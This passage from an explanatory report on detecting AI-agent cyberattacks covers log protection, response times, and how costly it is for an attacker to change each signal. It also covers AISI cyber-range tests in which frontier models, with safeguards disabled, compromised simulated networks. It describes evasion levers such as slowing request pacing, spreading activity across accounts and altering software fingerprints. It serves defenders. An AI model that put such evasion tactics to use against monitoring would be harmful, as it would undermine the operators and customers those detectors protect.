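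Protecting logs is part of the remedy. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends keeping them on a separate, tamper-resistant platform and watching for disabled security tools. Detectors that use different evidence, such as a decoy and a check on record ownership, are also less likely to all miss the same attack.

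Detection is much less valuable when defenders expel attackers too late. If they act in time on only a quarter of their detections, a 20% detection rate is worth no more than a 5% rate where they act in time on every detection. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. According to the FBI, some ARTEX attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. MeriTalk also cites Elastic research in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

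A service can gain time by slowing risky actions for everyone. Lohn's examples include requiring a person's approval, limiting the speed of data transfers and locking accounts. A shop might hold every change to a refund account for a day, which would inconvenience some customers but give staff time to read any alert. Automatic responses are faster than staff review, but a false alarm then blocks an honest customer before anyone checks it.

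The illustration is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes the defender can detect only failures. Successful steps also leave evidence, such as a log of one account reading hundreds of other customers' records.

### What it costs to change a signal

The detection rate is likely to fall if the agent can work out which signal exposed it, so defenders benefit from signals that are hard for the agent to change. The Pyramid of Pain ranks the indicators used for alerts by this difficulty. *Summiting the Pyramid* (2024), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, extends the idea to detection rules and scores each rule by the effort an attacker would need to evade it.

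*Summiting The Pyramid v3.0.0* describes five levels. The lowest covers short-lived values, the next two cover tools the attacker brings and tools already present at the target, and the top two cover behaviour that some or all versions of a technique require. The centre designed the scheme mainly for attacks on computers and networks, but a similar order applies to the signals a website or API receives.

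| Signal | What the attacker has to change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses | The name it gives, its account or its network connection | Little time or money |
| Software traits | The browser or framework, while keeping its traits consistent | Engineering work and testing |
| Timing | The pace and regularity of its requests | A slower attack |
| Actions the goal requires | The route to the goal, or the goal itself | The attack may become impossible |

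This order has exceptions. An attacker can easily abandon a name, but to sign requests as a well-known company they would have to steal that company's key. Software traits take no effort to change if the agent already runs in an ordinary browser, and updates can make a fingerprint useless anyway.

Changing the timing of requests to avoid detection slows an attacker down. An agent that sends 5,000 requests at five a second finishes in about 17 minutes. At one request a minute, it needs about three and a half days, during which the defender may fix the flaw or cancel the stolen password. But an operator running hundreds of agents can let each one wait while the others work, so a slow pace hinders the operator less than it would hinder a person attacking one target at a time.

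Current attack tools make little use of this option. Help Net Security reports that they sacrifice stealth for speed, and that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre therefore expects them to touch decoys. CISA advises defenders to watch for bursts of activity. These measures are sensible for now, but the tools' developers and users could stop favoring speed.

### Required actions and permitted actions

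Detectors can look for the actions an attack requires, because an attacker cannot avoid these by changing its software or its pace. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes some observable behaviours as unavoidable in any version of a technique. For example, to read other customers' orders through an API, a client has to request records that belong to those customers. It can change the sequence of its requests, spread them over a month or use several accounts, but if the API logs each record's owner, the owner still won't match the account requesting the record.

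Experience with current attack agents supports this view. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) draws on many incidents at US government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA concludes that agents make attacks faster and more numerous and use a wider variety of routes, but do not change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. Defenders can therefore keep looking for the same techniques, at least while attackers use today's tools.

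More capable models may find new techniques, so detection is more robust when it targets actions that an attacker cannot reach the goal without. For example, a rule that detects one way of stealing a password may miss another, but a rule that detects an administrator's password being used from an unfamiliar computer covers both, provided that the attacker uses the password from such a computer.

An attack may instead consist entirely of permitted actions. Suppose a ticket site allows each customer four tickets, and 1,000 agents with separate accounts buy 4,000 tickets for resale. Each agent searches, chooses seats and pays, as an ordinary customer would. The site refuses nothing, so p is 1 at every layer, and the agents' chance of success under the formula is 100% however high d is. Layers of detection that depend on failed attempts cannot detect this attack.

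The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Detection Engineering* calls a technique "ambiguous" if its observable traits are not enough to establish intent. Version 3 of the Center's *Summiting the Pyramid* proposes considering the context of such a technique and the other techniques that occur alongside it. The ticket site might find that hundreds of accounts share a payment card or delivery address, or that their tickets soon appear on a resale site.

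The attacker can respond by using a different card and address for each account, but this costs more than changing a browser. Defenders can also use context from outside the traffic. An insurer that suspects inflated claims can ask patients whether they received the treatment, and the agent can't change their answers by behaving differently on the API.

Required actions are therefore the most durable signals, but they only help detection if something distinguishes an attacker's use of them from a customer's. Record ownership does this well for stolen orders. For ticket purchases, the service may have no comparable way to tell the two apart until it has linked many accounts, and the tickets may be gone by then.

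### Capability tests and the missing defenders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its best-known results show that models are rapidly getting better at attacking, but provide little evidence about how well they evade detection.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

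Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, is much harder. It has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, stronger security controls and no planted route for an attack. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

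Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, software that monitors individual computers for malicious activity, but it had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. This resembles the row of the illustration where d is zero. Nobody expelled the agents, so they could keep trying until they succeeded or used up their budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the agents also needed enough skill to succeed.

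Other features of the test favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error gave the models access to internal services from the start. The network was small, with no real users or cloud login services.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters.

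The running times suggest that hardening a network can help detection by slowing attacks down. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A team that needed an hour to approve a shutdown could have stopped either run if it had noticed the attack early enough, but an hour would be too long for an attack that takes only minutes.

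The median run cost $168, so 500 runs would cost about $84,000, which a well-funded group could afford. The group would still need access to a similarly capable model without safeguards. Haigh expects openly released models to reach comparable skill during 2027, and attackers could run those without a model provider monitoring them.

Newer models can also do more for the same money. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security testing organisation Irregular, reports that the model exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Its successful runs were also substantially cheaper, assuming both models cost the same per token.

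Tests with an active defender are rarer. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success rates fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the network set-up, when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company is promoting its own defensive software. Closing ports could also interrupt legitimate work, so a fair test would have to count those interruptions as well as the attacks stopped.

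In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Mathur reports two changes for the next version of Zero Energy: stronger network isolation and a choice of starting points inside or outside the network. To estimate d for a capable agent, AISI would also need to record how often defenders noticed its failed attempts, how long they took to expel it, and how much harmless activity they stopped by mistake.
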